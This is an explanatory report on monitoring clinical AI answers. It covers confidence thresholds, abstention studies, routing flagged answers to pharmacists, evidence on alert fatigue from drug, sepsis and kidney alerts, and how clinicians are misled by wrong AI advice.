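Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the example hospital, the monitor withholds 135 of 1,000 answers, so coverage is 86.5%. Ten of the 865 answers shown are wrong, so risk is 1.2%. The table gives coverage and risk at other thresholds, assuming the monitor's scores follow the same two bell curves.

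| Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 21 | 97% | 3.0% |
| 48 | 34 | 92% | 1.7% |
| 95 | 40 | 86.5% | 1.2% |
| 190 | 45 | 76.5% | 0.7% |

Withholding the 31 most suspect answers stops 21 errors and loses 10 right answers. Moving from the fourth row to the fifth stops only 5 more errors but loses another 95 right answers, or 19 for each error stopped. How many answers to withhold depends on how much worse a missed error is than a lost right answer.

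Real monitors usually reduce risk by less than the example monitor, which cuts it by more than three quarters. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on scientific claims and on questions about biomedical abstracts, and found that withholding the least confident answers often halved the risk.

Any method can reduce its risk by answering fewer questions, so a fair comparison has to hold coverage constant, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues. In *Med-CAM*, Halevy, Ghate and colleagues (2025) compared ways of measuring confidence in four small open models. A method based on word probabilities beat methods that ask the model how confident it is by up to 28 percentage points of accuracy. The direction of this result is plausible, because the models often reported high confidence in wrong answers. But the researchers chose the threshold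 that gave the highest accuracy on their development questions, as long as the model still answered at least three of them, so a method could score well while answering too few questions to be useful in a hospital.

### Leaving the decision to the model

Instead of using a monitor, a hospital might tell the model to abstain when it is unsure. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this with about 2,000 medical exam questions from two collections. They added an option to abstain and made a second version of each question, using another model to remove the most important fact.

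Human annotators reviewed 49 of the incomplete questions and judged that an expert would abstain on 38. The Qwen models under review abstained on only 5 of those 38, missing 87% of the cases where they should have abstained. They also abstained on 2 of the 11 questions that the annotators judged an expert would answer.

In the full results, two models failed in different ways. On questions from AMBOSS, a commercial study platform, GPT-4.1 never abstained, although its accuracy fell from 82% on the original questions to 65% on incomplete ones with the option to abstain. When asked to reason step by step without examples, Qwen2.5-7B abstained often, but not much more often on incomplete questions (66%) than on complete ones (56%).

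The test was somewhat unfair to the models, because the instructions said one option was correct and asked for their best effort. The abstention rate was exactly zero for all four OpenAI models in every AMBOSS condition, which may partly reflect how the researchers extracted the answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

Newer models still behave very differently from one another. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, October 2026) tested GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 on descriptions of 50 synthetic patients, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence. Each model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or hand the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two models chose different actions. When all the evidence was visible, Qwen asked for more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. A hospital that relies on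 the model to decide when to ask or defer would therefore get a different policy each time it changed supplier.

The option to ask is still useful. If a question about cefepime leaves out the patient's kidney function, the software should ask for it, since neither withholding the answer nor sending it to a pharmacist would supply the missing number. But in Qwen, the only model tested this way, facts it requested made it more likely to give a diagnosis than randomly chosen facts did, without reliably making it right more often. Adding the option to ask to the choice between diagnosing and abstaining prevented some wrong diagnoses but also removed some right ones.

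Commercial products tend to use a narrower rule based on what their search finds. UpToDate's Expert AI is "designed to avoid responding" if it finds no relevant UpToDate content, according to the company's own document, *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care*, by Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues. In the company's test on 1,066 questions, 3.9% of 15,681 claims possibly came from outside that content. The company puts the test's background noise at 1% to 4%, so the true rate could be close to zero. The document does not report how often the product declines to answer, or how often it should have. Such a rule can stop an answer that has no source, but not one where the model finds the right page and misreads it.

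### What clinicians do when the answer is missing

Simulations of withholding usually assume that people whose AI answer is withheld perform as well as people who never had the AI. Two experiments tested that assumption.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80 photographs because it was too uncertain to decide. For each photograph, participants saw the model's prediction, a note that the model had deferred, both, or neither. Because the study used wildlife photographs, its results are only suggestive for medicine.

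In a study by Bondi and colleagues, participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The researchers think the deferral message made people expect a hard picture and look more carefully. Showing the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When participants saw a wrong prediction without the deferral message, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. These results support withholding a doubtful answer, but the researchers warn that the pattern is unlikely to hold across other tasks and levels of expertise.

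It held only in part in a similar experiment with 259 hospital clinicians, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). The clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on real cases. An AI model scored each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. One group saw every score. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores. About 11% of the withheld scores were actually right, which imitates an imperfect monitor, though a far better one than most hospitals could build. The table gives the results for conditions where the AI's scores were wrong or withheld.

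| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. The difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. One explanation is that clinicians who saw a score for heart failure and none for pneumonia took the missing score as a sign that pneumonia was unlikely, even though they had ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness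 may explain a little of the difference.

The result matters most for a hospital that flags single claims. If the software deletes one doubtful sentence about a second antibiotic and shows the rest of the treatment plan, the doctor may conclude that the patient doesn't need a second antibiotic. The software should instead mark the gap with a note about what it has withheld, such as "dose not shown: check with pharmacy". Nobody has tested whether that wording would prevent the effect that Jabbour and colleagues found.

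Withholding answers also takes up clinicians' time. Assuming a doctor needs ten minutes to find an answer elsewhere, clinicians at the example hospital would spend 22.5 hours a day replacing the 135 withheld answers, including nearly 16 hours on questions the AI had answered correctly. For an emergency physician, the delay may matter more than the total hours.

Some doctors will not spend ten minutes when they can put the same question to a free chatbot on their phone, which the hospital does not monitor. If they did this for half of the withheld answers, and the chatbot made the same errors, 20 of the 40 errors that the monitor had stopped would reach them anyway. The number of wrong answers reaching doctors would rise from 10 a day to 30, but the hospital's records would still show 10. A hospital can get some idea of how often this happens by asking clinicians what they did after an answer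 was withheld. It can make this less common by putting a link to the drug reference and the pharmacist's number where the answer would have been.

### Routing to a second model

Passing a flagged answer to another reviewer delays it but keeps it available. A second model is the fastest and cheapest reviewer, but it may not flag cases it can't judge reliably. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared language models with physicians who rated the same clinical answers and could abstain when unsure. Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, but the two models that agreed best with them never abstained. Such a model's wrong verdicts are as definite as its right ones, so nothing prompts the software to call a human.

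A second model is therefore better used to reduce the number of flags to review than to make the final decision. If it confirmed flags at the same rates as GPT-5.4 did in Masimov and colleagues' study (82% of genuine errors and 48% of mistaken flags), the example hospital's 135 flags would shrink to about 79, and precision would rise from 30% to 42%. However, 7 more errors would reach doctors, in addition to the 10 that the monitor already misses.

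### Routing to a pharmacist or specialist

In the most thorough form of human review, a person checks every answer. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system called g-AMIE that interviews patients but gives them no individual advice. It writes a case note and a draft message, and a primary care physician later edits and approves the message or arranges a follow-up. In 60 simulated consultations, this review took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research. The arrangement suits patients who can wait for a message, but it would not suit a hospital's question-answering system, because at six minutes per answer, reviewing 1,000 answers a day would take 100 hours.

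At six minutes each, reviewing only the 135 flagged answers would take 13.5 hours. A pharmacist would spend about 20 minutes for every error found, or 80 minutes with the better model. The six minutes is again an assumption, and a hospital should time its own reviewers during the silent run.

Waiting time depends on when flags arrive as well as how many there are. If flags arrive at random over a ten-hour day, at an average of 13.5 an hour, and each pharmacist can clear 10 an hour, one pharmacist would fall behind and have about 35 answers unchecked at the end of the day. With two pharmacists, the standard formula for queues with several servers gives an average wait of 5 minutes before the check begins, so a doctor gets the answer after about 11 minutes. With three, the average wait is under a minute.

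Two pharmacists have little spare capacity for busy days. If flags rise by 30%, perhaps because an update changed the monitor's scores, the average wait goes from 5 minutes to 20. Filtering with a second model would leave 79 flags, which one pharmacist could handle with an average wait of about 23 minutes, or two with a wait of about one minute. Pharmacists who also have other duties will be slower, and flags tend to cluster around ward rounds.

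A pharmacist can check the cefepime dose but may not be able to judge a plan for a rare heart condition, so the software has to sort flagged questions by subject before sending them to a reviewer. The heart plan needs a specialist, who might reply the same afternoon or the next day. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch 90% of the 40 errors sent to them, four still get through, and a pharmacist's approval makes the doctor less likely to question them.

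### Matching the response to the flag

To choose a response to each flag, the software needs information on how soon the clinician must act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It can ask the clinician about urgency or infer it from the department, and it can estimate the potential harm from the subject of the question. The hospital should calculate flag precision from the silent run, separately for each type of question.

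The boundaries in the table below follow from the calculations above, and nobody has tested them in a hospital. At a precision of 10% and six minutes per check, a reviewer spends an hour on each error found, which seems a reasonable limit when the harm could be severe. Above 50% precision, withholding removes more wrong answers than right ones. Automatic correction breaks even at around 20%, but the rates behind that figure are uncertain enough to justify a wide margin.

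| Time until the clinician must act | Possible harm | Flag precision | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | Not yet measured | Log the flag and show the answer unchanged |
| Hours or days | Severe | Above 10% | Hold the answer and route it to a pharmacist or specialist |
| Hours or days | Severe | Below 10% | Filter the flags with a second model, then route the rest |
| Minutes | Severe | Above 50% | Withhold the doubtful claim, name what is missing and connect the clinician to the on-call pharmacist |
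| Minutes | Severe | Below 50% | Show the answer with a warning and its source while a pharmacist checks it |
| Any | Minor | Above 50% | Correct the answer automatically and run the monitor again |
| Any | Minor | Below 50% | Log the flag and show the answer unchanged |

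## What medication and monitoring alerts show about alert fatigue

A warning beside a doubtful AI answer helps only if the clinician acts on it. At the example hospital, about seven in ten warnings would be false. Hospitals have little experience with warnings on AI answers, but their software has warned doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses for more than twenty years. Researchers have recorded how doctors responded to those warnings, and some studies also assessed whether the doctors were right.

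### How often doctors override alerts

A prescribing alert appears when a doctor orders a drug that the software flags as risky for the patient. The doctor can change or cancel the order, or override the alert and go ahead. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them, depending on the study. Where reviewers checked the overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. Common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient, or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

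A high override rate therefore doesn't show that patients were harmed. The table's figures come from one study in the review, in which Nanji and colleagues examined alerts for outpatients. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
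| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode the allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. The setting also matters. In an intensive care unit covered by the same review, clinicians overrode kidney alerts even more often, at 97%, but reviewers judged 87.5% of those overrides appropriate.

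Even an inappropriate override often causes no harm. Five of the 23 studies looked for drug injuries, and Poly and colleagues list all five as finding more injuries after inappropriate overrides. But *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found only one study that specifically measured outcomes of allergy alerts, and in that study overridden alerts seldom led to harm. A low override rate doesn't prove that patients are safe, because a doctor who follows a mistaken alert may withhold a drug the patient needs.

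There is no sign that override rates have fallen. Légat and colleagues report that the rate for allergy alerts at two large medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. Clinicians at the University of Alabama at Birmingham overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, the highest of these rates. The hospitals and their software differ, so the figures don't form a trend.

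*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that 90% of the Alabama alerts concerned a drug other than the patient's recorded allergen, usually one in the same class. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert. Clinicians overrode alerts at almost the same rate whether the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening (98.5%) or not (98.9%).

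### Too many alerts, or too many useless ones

People use "alert fatigue" for several problems. If doctors get more alerts than they have time to read, the hospital should cut the number. If they have learned that most alerts are wrong or repeat something they already know, the hospital should make the alerts more accurate. Even good alerts may also lose their effect as they become familiar, in which case the hospital should change how they look from time to time.

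In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between 2010 and mid-2013, those clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. The researchers grouped the first two explanations as "cognitive overload" and compared them with the third, which they called desensitization. They could not check that many alerts for accuracy, so they instead counted repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

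The number of reminders and the share of repeats were each associated with lower acceptance in a statistical model that included both. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and a further 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The number of patients they saw made no difference. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but weaker, partly because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for a decline.

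If the first effect is causal, it limits how many reminders are useful. A clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit accepts 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the rate would fall to 14% and the total to 0.56. On these figures, each reminder after the third slightly reduces the total number accepted per visit.

The study can't establish the cause, though. It compared clinicians with one another, and some had sicker patients, who trigger more reminders. Accepting few reminders could also lead to more of them, because software may well show an ignored reminder again at the next visit. Other evidence on alert volume is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

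They found little support for desensitization. Of six new reminders they could follow over time, only one had a response rate that peaked early and then declined. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier trial they cite, the response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

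Some clinicians ignore alerts without being fatigued by them. One participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the alerts in their record system were ineffective, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved".

### Alarms in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied alarms under more controlled conditions, mostly with simulated aircraft and machinery. One of them, Joachim Meyer, distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is leaving the task alone while the alarm is silent (described in Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014, *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*). False alarms mainly reduce compliance, because people respond late or not at all once they expect an alarm to be false. When an alarm misses events, people start to check for themselves, so mainly reliance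 falls.

When an alarm seldom misses a failure, people may be less likely to catch the ones it does miss. In an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo that Onnasch and colleagues describe, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an alarm system monitored several displays for failures. The system was right 87%, 98% or 99.7% of the time. Volunteers caught fewer of its misses when it was more reliable, and long practice did not help. Other studies found that people adjusted their own checking quite well. Even when people catch fewer of the misses, the person and the alarm together usually detect more failures when the alarm is more reliable.

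People tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right, which psychologists call probability matching. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found this pattern in about 90% of subjects. The other 10% responded to nearly every alarm or to almost none.

Matching is a poor strategy, because if one flag with a 30% chance of being right is worth checking, then every such flag is, unless the clinician can tell which are more likely to be right. With F flags and a precision of p, a clinician who matches will check pF flags. If those are no more likely to be right than the rest, the checks will find p²F errors. The example hospital has 135 flags a day and a precision of 30%, so its clinicians would check 40 flags a day and find 12 of the 40 flagged errors. After the switch to the better model, there would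 be 107 flags a day at a precision of about 7%, so clinicians would check eight a day and find roughly three errors every five days. Clinicians can read the flagged answer and judge which flags look serious, so they should do somewhat better.

In the field data, clinicians' responses to drug alerts look worse than matching. If the 70% of Alabama alerts about a previously given drug were all false and the other 30% were all useful, matching would predict that clinicians accept about 30% of alerts, but they accepted 1.1%. Many of the other alerts were probably useless too, and some doctors who kept the order may have watched the patient more closely, which the software still counts as an override.

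### The disputed 70% rule

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments and estimated that people did worse with an aid, such as an alarm, than without one when the aid was right less than about 70% of the time (confidence interval 65% to 75%). *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a study of cockpit displays, suggests that they may do so because they keep depending on the aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

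The exact figure is doubtful. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis more formally for the US aviation regulator. Using 12 studies, they found a break-even point of 65%, with a confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Onnasch and colleagues then tested 65 students on a flight simulation with an alarm that gave no false alarms but missed some failures. Even when the alarm signalled only 68.75% of the failures, students who had it did better on the monitoring task than students without one. But they had to pay more attention to that task, and their performance on another task suffered.

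The rule is also hard to apply to error flags, because "reliability" in the pooled analyses is the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including every time it correctly stays silent. The example monitor is right about 895 of 1,000 answers, or 89.5%, which is well above the limit, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 95%. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Its reliability was above 65% when they counted all its correct silences and below 39% when they counted none. Without its correct silences, the example monitor is right in 40 of 145 cases, or 28%. A cutoff based on the share of alerts that are right would be more useful to a hospital, but the 12 studies did not yield one.

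### Sepsis alerts that were mostly false

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2021, more than half of US hospitals and health systems used record software from Epic, which also sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that University of Michigan researchers tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They used past records and excluded scores produced after a clinician had begun to respond.

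The Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which are unreliable, and dated its onset to when a clinician ordered treatment or tests. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already noticed. It raised an alert on nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study. In the outside tests cited by *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

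Epic has since released a better model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
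|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The new model outperformed the old one at every site, but 74% to 87% of its alerts were still false. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but not the best precision, because few of its patients had sepsis. The table slightly overstates the model's performance because it excludes patients who developed sepsis before the model could score them reliably, which it can't do in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. When they are counted, useful alerts reached only about 42% of Michigan's patients with sepsis.

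Neither study measured how clinicians responded, but research on wearable monitors for hospital patients gives some idea of what can happen. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerts reported mainly negative effects, and in some hospitals staff turned the alarms off.

### Kidney alerts that were right and did not help

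*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a large trial at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Software flagged 6,030 adults for a sudden decline in kidney function, which it detected from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear. Only 11 of them turned out not to have the condition, so false alarms can't explain the trial's results. For a random half of the patients, a pop-up alerted every doctor or other prescriber who opened the record. It linked to suggested tests but gave no advice specific to the patient. For the other half, the software recorded the alert without showing it.

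Prescribers did notice the alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of those without, and they tested urine a little more often. But within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts had got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without. The death rate was 8.9% in both groups.

The results differed between hospitals, however. Among the 765 patients at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of those with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients with alerts died, a difference that could easily be chance. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results, and they regard the finding as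 a hypothesis. Chance is still not a very convincing explanation for the higher death rate with alerts at the non-teaching hospitals, because the rate without alerts matched the rate at the same hospitals two years earlier.

The extra deaths remain unexplained. The researchers looked at fluids, drugs, kidney consultations and the number of other alerts, and none accounted for the deaths. They suggest the alert may have distracted doctors from more important work, or led them to act when no action was needed.

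Later studies also found that kidney alerts change care more than outcomes. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a set of recommended treatments in a trial of 2,208 patients and found no clinical benefit. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths, though kidney injury progressed less often in patients with alerts.

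### Remedies

Hospitals most often respond to alert fatigue by removing alerts that nobody heeds. Ancker and colleagues cite a before-and-after study at a children's hospital, where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen even if pharmacists responded to each remaining alert exactly as before. If they override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%. Removing the alerts may still be worthwhile because it spares pharmacists those 50 interruptions.

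Suppressing repeated alerts looks promising, but the evidence is indirect. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient had already tolerated the drug, though they did not test this. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing the sepsis alert for eight hours after each firing. The number of alerts fell substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

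Hospitals can also rank alerts by severity and interrupt the doctor only for the serious ones. In 2009 Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One ranked its alerts in three tiers, and the other showed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe interactions the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital didn't allow doctors to override those alerts, which explains the 100%.

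A hard stop is an alert that the doctor can't override. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested an alert that was nearly a hard stop. It blocked doctors from combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that increases the risk of bleeding. Doctors gave up the second drug after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. Figures for outpatients suggest that such delays could be common, since a hard stop on every allergy alert would have prevented 6 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts but blocked 71 appropriate ones.

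A newer idea is software that learns which alerts each doctor ignores and stops showing them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review, reports that single-site studies have so far shown that this is feasible. The risk is that such software would learn to hide the kidney alerts that outpatient doctors overrode 78% of the time, even though most of those overrides were wrong.

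### What carries over to flags on AI answers

Error flags will have the same problem as sepsis alerts, which are mostly false, because wrong answers are also uncommon. The findings on repeated alerts probably apply too, so a doctor who asks three follow-up questions about cefepime shouldn't see the same flag on every answer unless something new is in doubt. The kidney trial suggests that a flag should identify the doubtful claim and include what to do about it, although even a correct, specific flag might not improve outcomes.

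Override rates for prescribing alerts are a poor guide to how doctors will respond to error flags on AI answers. A prescribing alert is about the doctor's own decision. The doctor has usually examined the patient and often knows something that isn't in the software, such as that the patient took the same drug last year, which is why so many overrides are right. An error flag is about the AI system's answer. A doctor who asks the system about a dose is often unsure and frequently working outside their own field, so they have less reason to defend the answer and may heed a flag more readily. But they are also less able to tell a true flag from a false one, and heeding it means looking up the answer elsewhere, perhaps for ten minutes.

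If the example hospital's doctors treated flags as the Alabama doctors treated allergy alerts, they would act on fewer than one of the 40 flagged errors a day. With probability matching, they would act on 12. If they checked every flag, they could catch all 40.

Doctors' reliance on the flags could cancel part of that gain. Before the hospital introduces flags, its doctors might catch 3 of the 10 errors that the monitor misses, because they read every answer with some suspicion. If they come to assume that unflagged answers have been checked, they may catch none.

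## How clinicians treat wrong AI answers, with and without a warning

The assumption that doctors catch 3 in 10 unflagged errors by themselves was a guess, and it may be too high for junior doctors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in npj Digital Medicine that gave junior clinicians medical information from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. In simulated encounters, they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations (statements the model had made up), and 13% of the clinicians detected none. The clinicians did no better when an error could do more harm. At a 15.8% detection rate, doctors at the example hospital would catch about 8 of the 50 wrong answers they receive each day.

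Experienced doctors would probably catch more errors in AI answers, but training alone doesn't make them easy to see. *MedHalu* (2024) reports that even trained professionals had low accuracy when looking for hallucinations in answers to health questions.

Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots clinicians needed to edit nearly all drafts. The drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians write themselves. Frequent editing does not show that clinicians find the errors, because a doctor could cut a draft by half and still leave a wrong dose in it.

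### Physicians misled by ChatGPT

Finding errors is a different task from making good decisions, since a doctor can reach the right diagnosis without noticing what was wrong with the advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial of how wrong AI advice affects decisions. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

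Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given a set containing errors. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group given errors. These averages include three cases where both groups got good advice. If the errors affected accuracy only in the other three, the physicians given flawed advice got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of those.

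About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was presumably larger. The trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

### When physicians change their minds

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined when physicians follow an AI system and when they resist it. They built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, searches again if the results seem insufficient, and writes an answer with citations. They used it with Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a hospital could run on its own computers.

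Forty-six physicians from 21 countries who assess skin conditions answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and finally kept or changed their original choice. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Readers can also use the published counts to separate the decisions by whether CORA was right.

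| | Decisions | Physician right alone | Physician right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Physicians improved overall after seeing CORA's answers, but on the questions that CORA got wrong, they went from being right about half the time to about a third. They also did slightly worse overall than CORA alone, which was right in 87.5% of the decisions. Some of the overall gain may have come from thinking about the questions twice, which the study could not rule out because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

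Chanda and colleagues summarise reliance with two measures. In the 171 decisions where the physician was wrong and CORA was right, physicians adopted CORA's answer 110 times (64.3%). In the 48 decisions where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 31 times (64.6%). Someone who always deferred to CORA would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. Averaged over the two measures, the physicians did better than either. They still abandoned 23 right answers, 17 after wrong advice from CORA and 6 even though CORA agreed with them, perhaps by accident.

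Both measures changed greatly with the physician's opinion of the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. A cited passage can be about the right drug or disease without establishing the answer. For example, a guideline that gives the cefepime dose for people with healthy kidneys may seem to support 6,000 mg a day, but it doesn't cover a patient whose kidneys have stopped working.

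The fall from 92% to 35% is large, but it is based on only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure is 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its citations generously. If so, the ratings would partly reflect persuasion rather than cause it. Chanda and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling physicians, above every rating, to judge the support separately from whether the answer was right. They also cite a study in which randomly chosen citations raised people's stated trust in AI answers, which makes a causal effect more plausible.

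Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. When the majority found that a citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found no support. If a hospital treated "no citation supports this" as an error flag, it would have caught 13 of CORA's 24 wrong answers, with a flag precision of 34%. It would have missed the other 11, which seemed well supported. Physicians who read the sources carefully therefore performed about as well as many of the automated monitors.

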